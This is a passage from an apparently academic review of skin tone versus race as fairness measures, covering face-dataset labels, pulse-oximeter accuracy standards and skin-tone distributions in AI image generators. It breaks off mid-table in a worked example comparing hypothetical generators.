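Some researchers have used racial words as skin-tone labels. In *Skin Deep*, Barrett, Chen and Zhang reviewed 50 computer-vision papers from 2017 to 2022 and found 13 that used both race and skin-tone data. Six of these gave race only as background information, and three, including *Gender Shades*, used it to choose images. The other four used racial words as the skin-tone scale. One had a category called "Asian-skin", and another sorted people into "Caucasians", "Yellows" and "Blacks". A third used "Black", "South Asian", "Northern Asian" and "White", on the grounds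 that people from the same region have similar skin.

Such labels omit the information that a skin-tone label is supposed to provide. In the archive that Lu and colleagues analysed, Pakistani skin is on average about 11 lightness points darker than Japanese skin. If the "Asian" faces in a test set are mostly Japanese, a program that fails on darker skin could still appear to work for Asian people in general. "Yellow" also describes colour poorly, since the Thai, Arabian and Pakistani groups in that archive all have higher average yellowness than the Chinese and Japanese groups.

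Many face collections make the opposite substitution and use appearance in place of race. Their race labels come from annotators who look at pictures of strangers, not from the people in the pictures. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested how consistent these labels are across four collections that all divide people into Black, White, Asian and South Asian. They:

1. trained a separate classifier on each collection, so that it learned how the annotators of that collection assigned race;
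2. gave all four classifiers the same faces;
3. calculated how well the classifiers agreed, using a version of kappa (1 is perfect agreement).

Each classifier matched the race labels for 81% to 93% of new faces from its own collection, but averaged 72% to 81% across the other three collections.

The classifiers might disagree because they learned different rules for assigning race, or because they were trained on different kinds of faces. Khan and Fu split each collection into three parts and trained a new classifier on each part. Classifiers from the same collection usually agreed more than the four original classifiers did, despite having a third as much data. Khan and Fu take this as evidence that the original classifiers learned different rules. However, the three parts of a collection also contain similar kinds of faces, so the test cannot fully separate the two explanations.

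Agreement was highest for faces labelled Black (0.78 on average) and lowest for faces labelled White (0.62). Khan and Fu suspected that the collections contained a narrower range of Black people than of White people. They gathered 298 photographs of people from eight ethnic groups, two from the region associated with each racial category, and had the original classifiers label them.

| Expected category | Group with higher agreement | Group with lower agreement |
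|---|---|---|
| Black | Gambian (0.89) | Ethiopian (0.58) |
| White | Icelandic (0.94) | Sardinian (0.49) |
| Asian | Korean (0.96) | Filipino (0.47) |
| South Asian | Bengali (0.70) | Balochi (0.35) |

Khan and Fu conclude that the face datasets partly encode racial stereotypes and exclude people who do not fit them. The classifiers were most likely to agree that a person was White if that person was blond. If the "Black" faces in a dataset mostly resemble West Africans, a program could do well on those faces and still fail on many Ethiopians.

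The evidence for stereotyping is suggestive but limited. Each ethnic group had only 27 to 49 photographs, which came from lists of public figures, festivals and travel photography. Some groups also live near the border between two regions, where any set of racial categories would produce disagreement. Khan and Fu did not measure skin tone, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement about Ethiopians came from skin tone and how much from facial features.

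### Race in place of skin tone in pulse oximetry

Medical research on pulse oximeters shows what can happen when researchers use race as a proxy for skin tone. A pulse oximeter, usually a clip on the finger, estimates the percentage of haemoglobin in arterial blood that is carrying oxygen. It shines red and infrared light through the finger. Haemoglobin absorbs the two colours differently depending on whether it is carrying oxygen. Each signal has a part that varies with the heartbeat (AC) and a steady part (DC), and the device bases its reading on a ratio:

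R = (AC_red / DC_red) / (AC_infrared / DC_infrared)

Melanin also absorbs the light that pulse oximeters use, but the amount of melanin does not change with the heartbeat. In theory, it weakens the pulsing (AC) and steady (DC) parts of the signal by the same proportion, so its effect cancels out, but the cancellation appears to be incomplete. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation* (Martin, Johns and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 studies, most of which reported that oximeters read too high in people with darker skin or from ethnic groups that the researchers assumed to have darker skin. Doctors may then overlook dangerously low oxygen.

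Concern about this problem grew in 2020, when researchers reported that oximeters missed low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. That comparison and most later ones used race. Hospitals often record race but do not routinely measure skin colour, according to *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites*. The studies in the 2024 review covered more than 222,000 people, but researchers had assessed the skin tone of only 2,353 (1.1%). Nearly all the participants came from the 18 studies based on existing hospital records, none of which assessed skin tone.

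Melanin is the suspected cause of the errors, and race is a weak proxy for it. A comparison by race puts light-skinned Black patients in the group that researchers expect to have the largest errors, even though melanin should have little effect on their readings. This tends to make the effect of dark skin look smaller than it is. Differences between racial groups in illness or treatment could also bias the comparison in either direction.

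In *Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race*, Marlar, Knabe and colleagues (2024) had data on both race and skin tone for 579 patients at a California hospital. Patients reported their own race, and research staff compared each patient's skin with pictures of hands in different shades, using the Massey-Martin scale, which runs from 0 (no pigment) to 10 (the darkest skin). Marlar and colleagues compared 4,030 oximeter readings with the oxygen levels in blood samples.

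Skin scores ranged from 1 to 9 among Black patients and from 1 to 6 among White patients, with medians of 6 and 2 respectively. The difference in medians shows that race was quite informative about skin tone, but the ranges overlapped so much that an individual patient's skin tone could not be reliably inferred from race.

The oximeter read an average of 0.55 percentage points too high for Black patients and 0.17 points too low for White patients, a difference of 0.72 points. Pooling the published averages by skin score gives a similar difference of 0.68 points between patients with scores of 4 to 6 and those with scores of 1 to 3. Marlar and colleagues found no clinically significant difference by either race or skin colour, and concluded that self-reported race is not a substitute for skin colour.

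The study is weak evidence that oximeters work equally well on dark skin. About 90% of the readings came from patients with skin-colour scores of 1 to 4, and only 11 patients had a score of 7 or higher. The oximeters missed dangerously low oxygen in only 20 readings, too few to compare groups. The patients had all taken part in trials sponsored by Masimo, whose technology the oximeters used. Staff judged skin colour by eye, so race may have influenced the scores.

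### Why a small average difference can matter

*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, published in January 2026, provides much stronger evidence about dark skin. The researchers measured the skin tone of 903 intensive-care patients in England with a spectrophotometer. They deliberately recruited more people with darker skin, and about half of the patients were "brown" or "dark" by ITA. They tested five fingertip oximeters that the National Health Service had supplied to people with covid at home. At the same true oxygen level, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 points higher on average for patients with dark skin (an ITA of −44°) than for those with light skin (46°).

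The difference of about 0.7 points in the Californian data lies within this range. Whether such a difference matters depends on how people use the reading. The British scheme told patients to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or lower. For a patient whose true level is 92%, a reading above 94% would be falsely reassuring. If the device's readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, about 16% of them will be above 94% when the average reading is 92%, and about 31% when the average is 93%.

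The British researchers found that when the true oxygen level was 92% or lower, the oximeters read above 94% in 1% to 27% of cases for lighter-skinned patients and in 8% to 62% of cases for darker-skinned patients, depending on the model. The devices gave fewer false alarms for darker-skinned patients, as one would expect if the readings for these patients were too high. A small average error therefore doesn't show that an oximeter is safe for people with dark skin.

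### Standards that specify skin tone

American guidance from 2013 recommended testing oximeters on at least ten healthy people, including at least two with dark skin, or 15% of the group if that was more. The International Organization for Standardization goes further in *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), the third edition of its standard for pulse oximeters. The new edition requires more participants than the previous one and equal contributions from across the range of skin pigmentation. It also lowers the maximum permitted error and requires manufacturers to determine "differential bias", which here means how much a device's average error for each person depends on their pigmentation.

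A 2025 draft of the standard called for at least 24 participants, with at least six in the three darkest categories of the Monk scale and six in the lightest categories, according to *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*. Draft American guidance asks for at least 12.5% of participants to have an ITA below −50°, but Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues found that the number of participants who meet that threshold depends on the instrument.

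Manufacturers need to calculate differential bias separately because the usual measure of accuracy can hide it. That measure is the root-mean-square error:

A_rms = √[average of (reading − true level)²]

An oximeter might have a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points and also read 3 points too high for everyone with dark skin. If two of ten participants have dark skin, its root-mean-square error (A_rms) is √(4 + 0.2 × 9), or 2.4 points. If half of them do, the error rises only to 2.9. Oximeters approved in the United States are expected to have an error of 2 to 3 points, so this one could pass with either group despite its bias. Recruiting a balanced group makes the bias easier to detect, but testers still have to compare the device's errors across skin tones.

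ISO's requirement concerns pigmentation, so recruiting by race would not reliably meet it. A manufacturer could enrol equal numbers of Black and White people and still include few with very dark skin.

### Discrimination that follows race

Melanin can interfere directly with an oximeter, but much discrimination depends on race in ways that have little to do with skin tone. An employer may reject a job application because the name suggests the applicant is Black, without ever seeing the person. A fairness test that recorded only skin tone could miss this. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) argue more broadly in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* that race is a product of institutions and social relations, not a natural property of individuals, and that researchers should not equate it with appearance.

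One of their examples is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it gave Black and White defendants high risk scores at different rates. COMPAS did not analyse photographs, so sorting defendants by skin tone would have been an indirect way to study a racial disparity. Buolamwini and Gebru would presumably agree, since they recommended race labels for this kind of system.

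Hanna and colleagues also distinguish several things that researchers may mean by race, following the sociologist Wendy Roth. A person's own sense of identity may be the best measure for studying voting or social networks. The box that someone ticks on a form suits population statistics and rates of disease. The race that other people perceive is more relevant to discrimination, whether or not it matches the person's identity. Skin colour and other physical features are also suitable for studying discrimination. Hanna and colleagues welcome the shift towards physical categories in tests of computer vision but say it is not a complete solution.

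Software that receives only a picture can arguably respond to race only through appearance, and Hanna and colleagues accept that perceived race and physical appearance merge in this case. But appearance includes hair and facial features as well as skin tone. Khan and Fu's classifiers could usually reproduce race labels even though two of the four categories, White and Asian, include many people with similar skin tones. A program could therefore treat two people with the same skin tone differently because it has learned to recognise features associated with race.

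### How much each test would miss

How much racial discrimination a skin-tone test would detect depends on how far the groups overlap. Consider a system that rejects 40% of one racial group and 20% of another, regardless of skin tone. The groups are equally large, and a researcher who does not know anyone's race divides all the people into a lighter half and a darker half. If lightness follows a bell curve in each group, then:

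gap between halves = gap between races × [2Φ(|μ_A − μ_B| / (σ_A + σ_B)) − 1]

The symbols are those of the overlapping index, with a separate standard deviation for each group. With the lightness figures from the archive, the true gap of 20 percentage points would appear as:

- 18.5 points if the groups were African and Caucasian;
- 10.6 points if they were Pakistani and Caucasian;
- 2.3 points if they were Chinese and Caucasian.

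The researcher would detect most of the discrimination in the first case and almost none in the last.

A comparison by race has the same weakness when the harm follows skin tone. If the system instead rejects 40% of the darker half and 20% of the lighter half, regardless of race, the gaps between the racial groups are again 18.5, 10.6 and 2.3 points. Comparing African and Caucasian people by race or by skin tone would reveal a disparity, but neither comparison would show which of the two the system was responding to.

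Wilson and colleagues chose to measure skin tone partly to avoid treating race as biological or visually stable. Their method works well for finding out which tones an image generator produces, but it doesn't measure hair, clothing or facial features. It would not detect stereotyping if a generator gave a racial group a realistic range of skin tones but dressed every member in the same clichéd clothes.

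### Choosing the measure

Testing a system by race can show whether it disadvantages members of a social group, while testing it by skin tone can show whether it works less well for people with certain skin tones. The appropriate measure depends on how the harm is likely to arise. American anti-discrimination law also lists race and colour as separate protected characteristics.

| Possible harm | What to record |
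|---|---|
| A medical sensor is less accurate on dark skin | Skin tone, preferably with an instrument |
| Face-analysis software fails on certain faces | Apparent skin tone, and race or more specific ethnic groups |
| A system that uses text or records disadvantages a racial group | Race, either self-reported or as others perceive it |
| Darker-skinned members of a racial group receive worse treatment (colorism) | Skin tone within each racial group |
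| Generated images misrepresent a racial group | The group named in the request, and the tones in the images |

Recording race also has problems. ProPublica's journalists did not know how the county had assigned race to the defendants. Hanna and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may report a different race after their circumstances change, and that some "darken" themselves after unemployment or imprisonment. Reported race can then be partly a result of the disadvantage that researchers are trying to explain. Other sociologists compared five ways of measuring race and found a different pattern of inequality with each. Hanna and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several measures where possible and explaining how people came to be in each category.

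Recording both race and skin tone lets researchers estimate the effect of one while holding the other constant, but they need a larger sample if the two are closely related. In a standard linear regression, the relationship between them multiplies the variance of the estimated effect of skin tone by:

1 / (1 − R²)

R² is the share of the variance in skin tone that race accounts for. Among the Black and White volunteers in Iowa, this share was 81% for lightness, so the variance of the estimated effect of skin tone would be about 5.3 times as large as if skin tone were unrelated to race. Researchers would need roughly five times as many people to get the same precision. Among the Asian, Latino and White volunteers, the share was only 13%, and researchers would need about 15% more people.

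Light-skinned Black people and darker-skinned White people are especially informative in such a study because their skin tone is not typical of their race. Researchers who choose participants only from the lightest and darkest populations will find few people from either group.

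## Skin tones in generated images of racial groups

Judging whether an image generator misrepresents a racial group's skin tones requires comparing its images with real members of the group. So far, researchers have measured skin tones much better in generated images than in real people.

Wilson and colleagues studied Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL. They based their prompts on a published list of 93 stigmatised identities, which includes psoriasis, depression, homelessness and a criminal record. Seven are racial or ethnic: Asian American, Black/African American, Latina/Latino, Middle Eastern, multiracial, Native American and South Asian. White people are not on the list, so the study cannot show whether images of them are more varied than images of other groups. Each prompt was for a front-facing colour photo of a person with the identity, in daylight and against a neutral background. An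 additional "no stigma" prompt did not include an identity. Wilson and colleagues generated 50 images per prompt with each version, for a total of 14,100 images, including 1,050 for the racial and ethnic prompts.

Wilson and colleagues identified the skin pixels in each image with a neural network trained on celebrity portraits. They dropped images in which skin filled less than a tenth of the frame. They then used Thong and colleagues' method to get one colour per image, averaging the three largest clusters of skin pixels. For each prompt, they averaged these colours and used the CIEDE2000 colour-difference formula to calculate the difference (ΔE) between each image's colour and that average. A low mean ΔE indicates that the people in a set have similar skin tones.

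| Prompts | L* in 1.5 | L* in 2.1 | L* in XL | ΔE in 1.5 | ΔE in 2.1 | ΔE in XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven racial and ethnic identities | 62.2 | 54.8 | 48.9 | 7.18 | 7.92 | 5.04 |
| All 93 stigmatised identities | 66.6 | 59.5 | 57.4 | 8.17 | 8.37 | 4.56 |
| No stigma | 66.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 7.98 | 8.39 | 4.79 |

### Whether the racial prompts were more uniform

Wilson and colleagues conclude that Stable Diffusion gives racial and ethnic groups more uniform skin tones than other people, stigmatised or not. This describes versions 1.5 and 2.1 better than XL. In the two older versions, mean ΔE was lower for the racial prompts than for the no-stigma prompt, by 0.80 and 0.47 respectively. In XL it was slightly higher, by 0.25, and skin tones varied more for the racial prompts than for eight of the other twelve prompt categories. The larger change in XL was that skin tones became less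 varied for everyone. Between 2.1 and XL, mean ΔE fell by 36% for the racial prompts and by 43% for the no-stigma prompt. Wilson and colleagues suggest that XL may have lost information about skin tones that are rare in its training data.

Chance could account for all three gaps between the racial prompts and the no-stigma prompt. The no-stigma figure comes from a single prompt, with 50 images per version. If the standard deviation of individual images' distances from their average is about half the mean distance, the gap in version 1.5 has a standard error of about 0.6, and all three gaps are within one and a half standard errors of zero. The significance tests in the paper's table compare each version with the previous one, so they do not test these gaps.

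Less variation in skin tone for the racial prompts would not necessarily be a fault. A request for "a person" can produce people of several races, and a mixed population usually varies more in tone than the groups within it. Among the Black, White, Asian and Latino volunteers in Iowa, with each group weighted equally, L* has a standard deviation of about 11.3 overall but only about 6.6 within groups. A generator that reproduced those volunteers perfectly would therefore show about 40% less variation in lightness when the prompt named a race. In Stable Diffusion, mean ΔE was only 10% lower for the racial prompts than for the no-stigma prompt in version 1.5, and 6% lower in version 2.1. Such small gaps might mean that the no-stigma prompt produced too few kinds of people.

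Most people can see colour differences much smaller than XL's average of 5.04 for the racial prompts, which Wilson and colleagues call nearly imperceptible. A difference of 5 is a standard for an acceptable match. The 5.04 is the average distance from an image to the average of its set, and two images are usually further from each other than either is from that average. If the colours follow bell curves, the typical gap between two images is √2 times as large, or about 7.1.

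The skin archive that Lu and colleagues analysed allows a rough check, because its average distances from each group's average colour are nearly the same statistic. These distances range from 5.1 for Japanese skin to 6.9 for African skin. The figures for racial prompts in versions 1.5 and 2.1 are higher than all of them. XL's figure is just below the lowest, but the archive's distances are Euclidean and would be somewhat smaller under CIEDE2000, which would probably put XL within the range of real groups.

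This comparison has errors in both directions, because lighting differences add variation to the generated images and the archive mixes faces with palms and inner arms. XL's range could still be too narrow for "Asian American" and "Latina/Latino", which cover more varied populations than "Japanese" does, and an average over seven prompts could hide one very uniform group. Even so, the comparison gives no reason to think that the older versions showed too little variety within racial groups.

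### Why pooled collections of faces cannot settle it

Wilson and colleagues compared generated images with real faces, but not separately for each racial group. The real faces came from the Chicago Face Database (739 faces), CelebA (over 30,000) and FFHQ (over 70,000). The standard deviation of lightness (L*) was 8.2 in XL's images, 19% to 32% lower than the 10.1, 10.7 and 12.0 in the three collections. Hue angle varied 36% more in XL's images than in the Chicago database, but 46% to 56% less than in the other two.

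These figures pool real people of all races and generated people with all kinds of identities, so they depend on the racial mix of each set. Suppose a generator drew Black and White people with the same averages and spreads as the volunteers in Iowa. With equal numbers of each, the standard deviation of L* would be 13.4. If only one person in ten were Black, it would be 8.8, about a third lower, even though the variation within each group was unchanged. XL's smaller spread could reflect a different mix of people, less variety within each group, or both.

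Wilson and colleagues chose the collections partly because they underrepresent darker, yellower skin. They reason that if a generator produces a narrower range of skin tones than the collections contain, it must fall even further short of the range among real people. This is a reasonable argument about the overall range, but it does not show whether generated images of Black people, for example, vary less in skin tone than real Black people do.

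### Darker images of Black people

The evidence that the average shifted is stronger. In all three versions, the images for the Black/African American prompt were the darkest of the seven racial sets, and their average L* fell from 45.9 in version 2.1 to 32.7 in XL. The average over all the stigmatised identities fell by only about 2 points. A 13-point drop is far too large to be due to chance in a sample of 50 images, and a general change in exposure would have darkened the images for the other prompts too.

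Whether XL's average of 32.7 is too dark depends on the skin tones of real Black people. The Black volunteers in Iowa had an average lightness of 40.6 by colorimeter, and the Black basketball players in Colombe and colleagues' study averaged 45.0 in portraits. If lightness is normally distributed in each group, only about 12% of the people in either would be darker than XL's average. Version 2.1 was close to the portraits. The portraits are the better comparison because they record apparent tone, but professional athletes are not a representative sample, and the lighting was different.

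Wilson and colleagues say that the extent of the darkening is unique to Black people and results from increased stereotyping. But their own results include a larger fall in average L*, from 52.9 to 38.1, for the prompt "working class or poor", which names no race. XL may have associated poverty with dark-skinned people, which would also be a stereotype, but the darkening was not confined to Black people. The study also did not test whether the word "Black" had an effect as the name of a colour. Separate prompts for "Black" and "African American" people would help to show that.

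### Multiracial people and hypodescent

Hypodescent means assigning people of mixed ancestry to their lower-status group. The best-known example is the American "one-drop rule", which classified anyone with a known Black ancestor as Black. Wilson and colleagues report the first evidence of hypodescent in generated images. Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL generated multiracial people with dark skin on average, although most multiracial Americans in the research the paper cites are part White. Earlier work had found a similar pattern in CLIP, a model that matches words with pictures and that Stable Diffusion builds on.

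"Dark" here means an L* of 60 or below, which is a weak test. The no-stigma images in the same two versions averaged 58.1 and 58.3, so they were also "dark". Iowa's ten bi- or multiracial volunteers averaged 61.1, just above the cutoff. Someone halfway between the Black and White averages in Iowa would have an L* of 52.7 and count as dark without any hypodescent.

A better test would request images of people with one Black and one White parent and check whether their average skin tone was closer to that of the generated Black people or the generated White people. Photographs of real people with such parents would show what average to expect. Without a White prompt or a reference group of real people, the results are compatible with hypodescent but are only weak evidence for it.

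### Black people in newer generators

Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, studied three newer systems: Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, and Flux Schnell from the German company Black Forest Labs. Each request, such as "a person from Baltimore", specified an occupation, a place or a surname but no race. The researchers chose these cues because American courts accept them as indirect evidence of racial discrimination. They used 50 requests of each type and generated 100 images per request with each system. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that can interpret images, then classified each person as White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other.

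| Black people in | What makes them count as Black | Average L* |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa volunteers, by colorimeter | Their own report | 40.6 |
| Portraits of basketball players | Software, with human checks | 45.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | The request | 45.9 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | The request | 32.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | Gemini's label | 31.5 |
| Flux Schnell | Gemini's label | 48.0 |
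| Imagen 4 Fast | Gemini's label | 50.1 |

The three newer systems differ from each other by up to 18.6 points. In images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, Black people are about as dark as in those from XL, while in images from Flux Schnell and Imagen they are slightly lighter than the basketball players. Generators therefore do not all err in the same direction, and a conclusion about one company's models may not apply to another's.

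Small differences in this table mean little. Skin tones measured with Cook and colleagues' two cameras differed for the same faces by more than any gap in the table, and generators can imitate many kinds of photograph. Imagen's images also showed lighter Hispanic and Asian people than those of the other two systems, so its pictures may be brighter overall. Mucher and colleagues' software averaged all the skin pixels, including those in shadow, while Wilson and colleagues' software used only the largest clusters.

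Skin tones within racial groups varied most in Stable Diffusion 3.5's images, which had the highest average ΔE and also showed the darkest-skinned Black people. Imagen's images were the most uniform overall, and Gemini labelled only 172 of them as Black. These results compare the three generators only with one another, so they do not show whether any of them matches the range of skin tones among real people.

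Generated faces can also look alike even when their skin tones vary. Mucher and colleagues used face-recognition software to convert each face into a list of numbers, then calculated how similar these lists were within and between groups. In all three systems, faces labelled Black resembled each other more than faces in other groups did. Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced the most similar faces overall, despite its range of tones. In Imagen, faces with an L* below 40 had an average similarity of 0.41, compared with 0.18 for those between 40 and 55, but the darker set contained only 40 images. The recognition software could account for part of this pattern if it is worse at telling darker faces apart.

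### When looks decide the race

Mucher and colleagues found that, in most of the images, Gemini labelled people with an L* below 40 "Black". That could reflect what the generators drew, but Gemini may also have used skin tone to assign race, the same risk as with the software that labelled the basketball players. If so, the labelling would partly determine the range of skin tones within the group.

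The effect on the measured range can be large. Iowa's Black volunteers had an average L* of 40.6 and a standard deviation of 6.7. If a classifier never labeled anyone with an L* above 45 as "Black", a group with the same average and spread would lose about a quarter of its members. The rest would have an average of 37.7 and a standard deviation of 4.9, so the group would look darker and more uniform even though the pictures hadn't changed.

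Gemini cannot have used such a crude rule, because the people labelled Black in the Flux Schnell and Imagen images averaged 48 and 50. It must also have used faces, hair or other features. A milder version of the rule would still narrow the range of skin tones by an unknown amount.

Mucher and colleagues checked Gemini's race labels on 300 images against labels from two team members. The two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.79 and with Gemini at an average of 0.72. Agreement among all three was only 0.46 for the Hispanic label, and most disagreements were between Hispanic and White. Even high agreement would not remove the circularity, because the people also judged race by looks. Wilson and colleagues avoided this problem by naming the race in the request, so each image's group was the one requested, regardless of how the person looked.

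### What requests without a race can show

Naming a race in the prompt is also the practical way to get enough images of a racial group. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) requested 3,200 photorealistic pictures from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, using phrases such as "a person" and "someone". Software labelled 96.4% of the people White. It labelled 38 of OpenAI's 1,600 people Black and none of Google's, which is too few to estimate the range of skin tones among Black people. Newer models may not reduce the problem, since *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) reports that the share of White people in pictures of occupations rose slightly between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3 Medium.

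The study is more informative about how much measured skin tone can differ from pigment. Balestri corrected each picture for the colour of the light, estimated from the brightest parts of the background, and excluded the eyes, lips and nostrils. After these adjustments, 71% of Google's images for "a person" fell into Fitzpatrick types III and IV, compared with about 6% of OpenAI's, even though the software labelled nearly everyone from both systems White. Women made up 99% of those Google images, and Balestri observed that generated women often wore blush and other warm-toned make-up on the skin being measured. Make-up may therefore account for some of the apparent difference in skin tone.

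### Other words that change the tone

The range of tones for a group also depends on the other details in the request. Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026), in *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, asked three commercial systems for identity-card portraits of people in 210 occupations. Half of the requests were for a person from a high-income family and half for a person from a low-income family. None specified a race, although some included local job titles, such as "boda boda driver", that suggest a country. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, rated each face on the Monk scale, where higher numbers are darker.

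| System | High income | Low income | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2.88 | 4.42 | 1.54 |
| GPT-5 Image mini | 3.52 | 5.13 | 1.61 |
| Grok 2 | 4.26 | 5.06 | 0.79 |

The low-income people had darker skin in all three systems, which fits the dark skin of "working class or poor" people in Stable Diffusion XL. Maurya and colleagues had tested GPT-5 mini on photographs with known Monk labels, where its average error was 0.93 shades, compared with 1.46 for human volunteers. But the generated portraits also showed clothing and other signs of poverty, which might have led GPT-5 mini to rate the same skin as darker. Measuring the skin pixels as well would help rule this out.

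Hairstyle and scenery have similar effects. In *TrueSkin*, Haoming Lu (2025) asked three generators for people with one of six skin tones, from "pale" to "dark", while varying their hair, clothing and surroundings. Six annotators judged the results. With the generator FLUX.1-dev, requests that mentioned braided hair tended to produce darker skin even when "pale" was the only tone specified. Overall, 49 of 200 requests for pale skin succeeded, compared with 33 of 40 that also mentioned snow or night. If those 40 were among the 200, the success rate for the rest was 10%.

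Snow and moonlight can make skin look paler, so the annotators may have misjudged some of these images. Lu attributes the results to training pictures that link braids with darker people and cold places with pale people. A racial label could similarly produce a typical skin tone, along with typical hair and clothes.

Specifying a skin tone in the prompt does not reliably override these associations. The three generators produced the requested tone in only 56% to 61% of images. Training the best of them, Stable Diffusion XL, on pictures with skin-tone labels raised its rate from 61% to 65%. A user who wants a light-skinned Black woman with braids may have to try several times, and the first results tend to look like the stereotype.

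### A like-for-like test

*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) provides a model for a better test, although its subject is attractiveness. The study covered 27 generators, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2 and Midjourney v8, with prompts that named 14 racial, ethnic and national groups. It compared generated faces with photographs of people of the same racial group, scoring both with the same software. If the software favours White faces by a fixed amount, that bias cancels out in the comparison. White faces still gained 0.45 to 0.73 standard deviations more in attractiveness score from being generated than Black faces did.

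Alvero and colleagues also estimated the lightness of each face, but only to check whether it explained the differences in attractiveness. A study of skin tone could use the same design:

1. Choose one population, such as Black Americans, and recruit a representative sample of people who identify with it.
2. Photograph them in the conditions that the request will describe, and measure their faces with an instrument as well.
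3. Request images of the same population from the generator, using several ordinary wordings.
4. Extract the skin colour from the photographs and the generated images with the same software.
5. Compare the averages and the spreads.

For lightness, two numbers summarise the result:

shift = average L* of generated faces − average L* of real faces

spread ratio = standard deviation of generated faces / standard deviation of real faces

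An accurate generator would have a shift near 0 and a spread ratio near 1. A generator that gave everyone the same realistic brown skin would also have a shift near 0, but its ratio would be close to 0. One that varied skin tone realistically but made everyone too dark would have a ratio near 1 and a negative shift. Researchers could calculate the same numbers for redness and yellowness.

The overlapping index is a useful summary, but it does not distinguish a wrong average from too narrow a spread. If the skin tones of Black people in XL's images had the same spread as those of the basketball players, the difference in averages would still reduce the overlap to about 55%. A generator with the right average but half the spread would have an overlap of 68%.

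Repeating the test for several groups would help to show whether a difference comes from skin tone or from the photography. If the generated White, Black and Asian people are all about 5 points lighter than the real ones, brighter exposure is the likely cause. If only the Black people are lighter, exposure is a less likely explanation, though it can affect dark and light skin by different amounts. The instrument readings would show how closely the software's results match the actual skin of the people photographed, but the generated faces can't be checked this way.

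The prompt and the reference sample need to describe the same people, because generators respond differently to broad and narrow labels. A sample of Americans, for example, would be a poor standard for images of Nigerians. In Alvero and colleagues' study, faces generated for "Nigerian" scored differently from those generated for "Black", and the scores for "Indian" and "South Asian" also differed.

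Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, recommend stating the target distribution before generating any images. They score the result by adding up the squared differences between the observed and intended share of each class of skin tone:

alignment error = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the observed share of class i and qᵢ is the intended one. When there are no suitable statistics, the default target gives equal shares to all six Fitzpatrick types. That may suit a request for "a smiling person", but it would be unrealistic for a particular racial group, which should be compared with its own distribution. The score also doesn't depend on the order of the classes, so moving a tenth of the people to the next shade can change it as much as moving them to the opposite end of the scale. The shift in average lightness avoids this problem because it depends on how far they move.

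Current commercial systems do not always return an image. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in image generators, obtained images for 99.7% of its requests to GPT Image 2 but only 78.8% of those to Nano Banana 2. Most of the missing images were for requests about race, religion or profession. If a system refuses some wordings more often than others, the images it returns may not be typical of what users ask for, so researchers should report refusals for each group and wording.

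Fifty images per group would be too few to measure the spread well. For bell curves, the standard error of the spread ratio, as a fraction of the ratio, is about:

√[1/(2n) + 1/(2m)]

where n is the number of generated faces and m the number of real ones. With 50 of each, it is 14%, so a generator with 20% too little variation could easily pass as accurate. With 400 of each it is 5%, and a shortfall of that size would be hard to miss.

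## When a typical skin tone becomes a stereotype

The last step of the argument is that narrow depictions teach viewers how members of a group "should" look, which is a claim about people's beliefs and their consequences.

Psychologists usually treat a stereotype as a belief about the members of a group. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) write in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes* that such beliefs can influence attitudes (prejudice) and behaviour (discrimination). By this definition, only people can hold stereotypes, though pictures can express or spread them. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026), a study of AI companions with racial personas, adds that stereotypes reinforce one group's power over another by limiting the stereotyped group's options.

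Representational harm comes from how a group is depicted, rather than from denying it a loan, a job or a service. Wilson and colleagues describe it as depictions that erase certain groups or show them in a demeaning way. A set of portraits that gave everyone in a group the same brown skin would leave out its lighter and darker members, even if every portrait were flattering.

The step from a narrow depiction to harm combines three claims:

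- **Inaccuracy:** the pictures misrepresent the group's skin tones.
- **Belief:** the pictures change what viewers think about the group.
- **Harm:** the changed belief makes somebody worse off.

Inaccurate pictures of a group don't necessarily change how viewers treat people. Viewers might ignore the pictures, or they might come to believe that the group's skin is more uniform than it is but never treat anyone differently as a result.

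The word "should" also does more than describe what is common. It changes "most members of this group are about this brown" into "a real member of this group is about this brown," a standard that some members fail. Wang and colleagues asked Americans why they considered it harmful to associate certain objects with a gender, such as ovens with women. Excluding answers that only repeated that the association was a stereotype, 40% concerned what people should not do or be, 26% concerned what they should do or be, and only 13% concerned a negative trait. If skin tone works similarly, people may object to a typical tone mainly because it excludes members who lack it.

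### Three generators asked for the same group

Suppose that three image generators receive many requests for a portrait of a Black player in the American women's basketball league. In the portraits that Colombe and colleagues measured, these players had an average lightness (L*) of 45.0, a standard deviation of 10.4 and a range from 20.5 to 71.3. The generators differ only in the skin tones they produce:

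- *Fixed* gives everyone the average lightness.
- *Matched* produces each tone as often as it occurs among the real players, assuming a bell curve.
- *Equal* produces every tone in the players' range equally often.

| Generator | Average L* | Standard deviation | Lighter than 60 | Darker than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 45.0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Matched | 45.0 | 10.4 | 7% | 7% |
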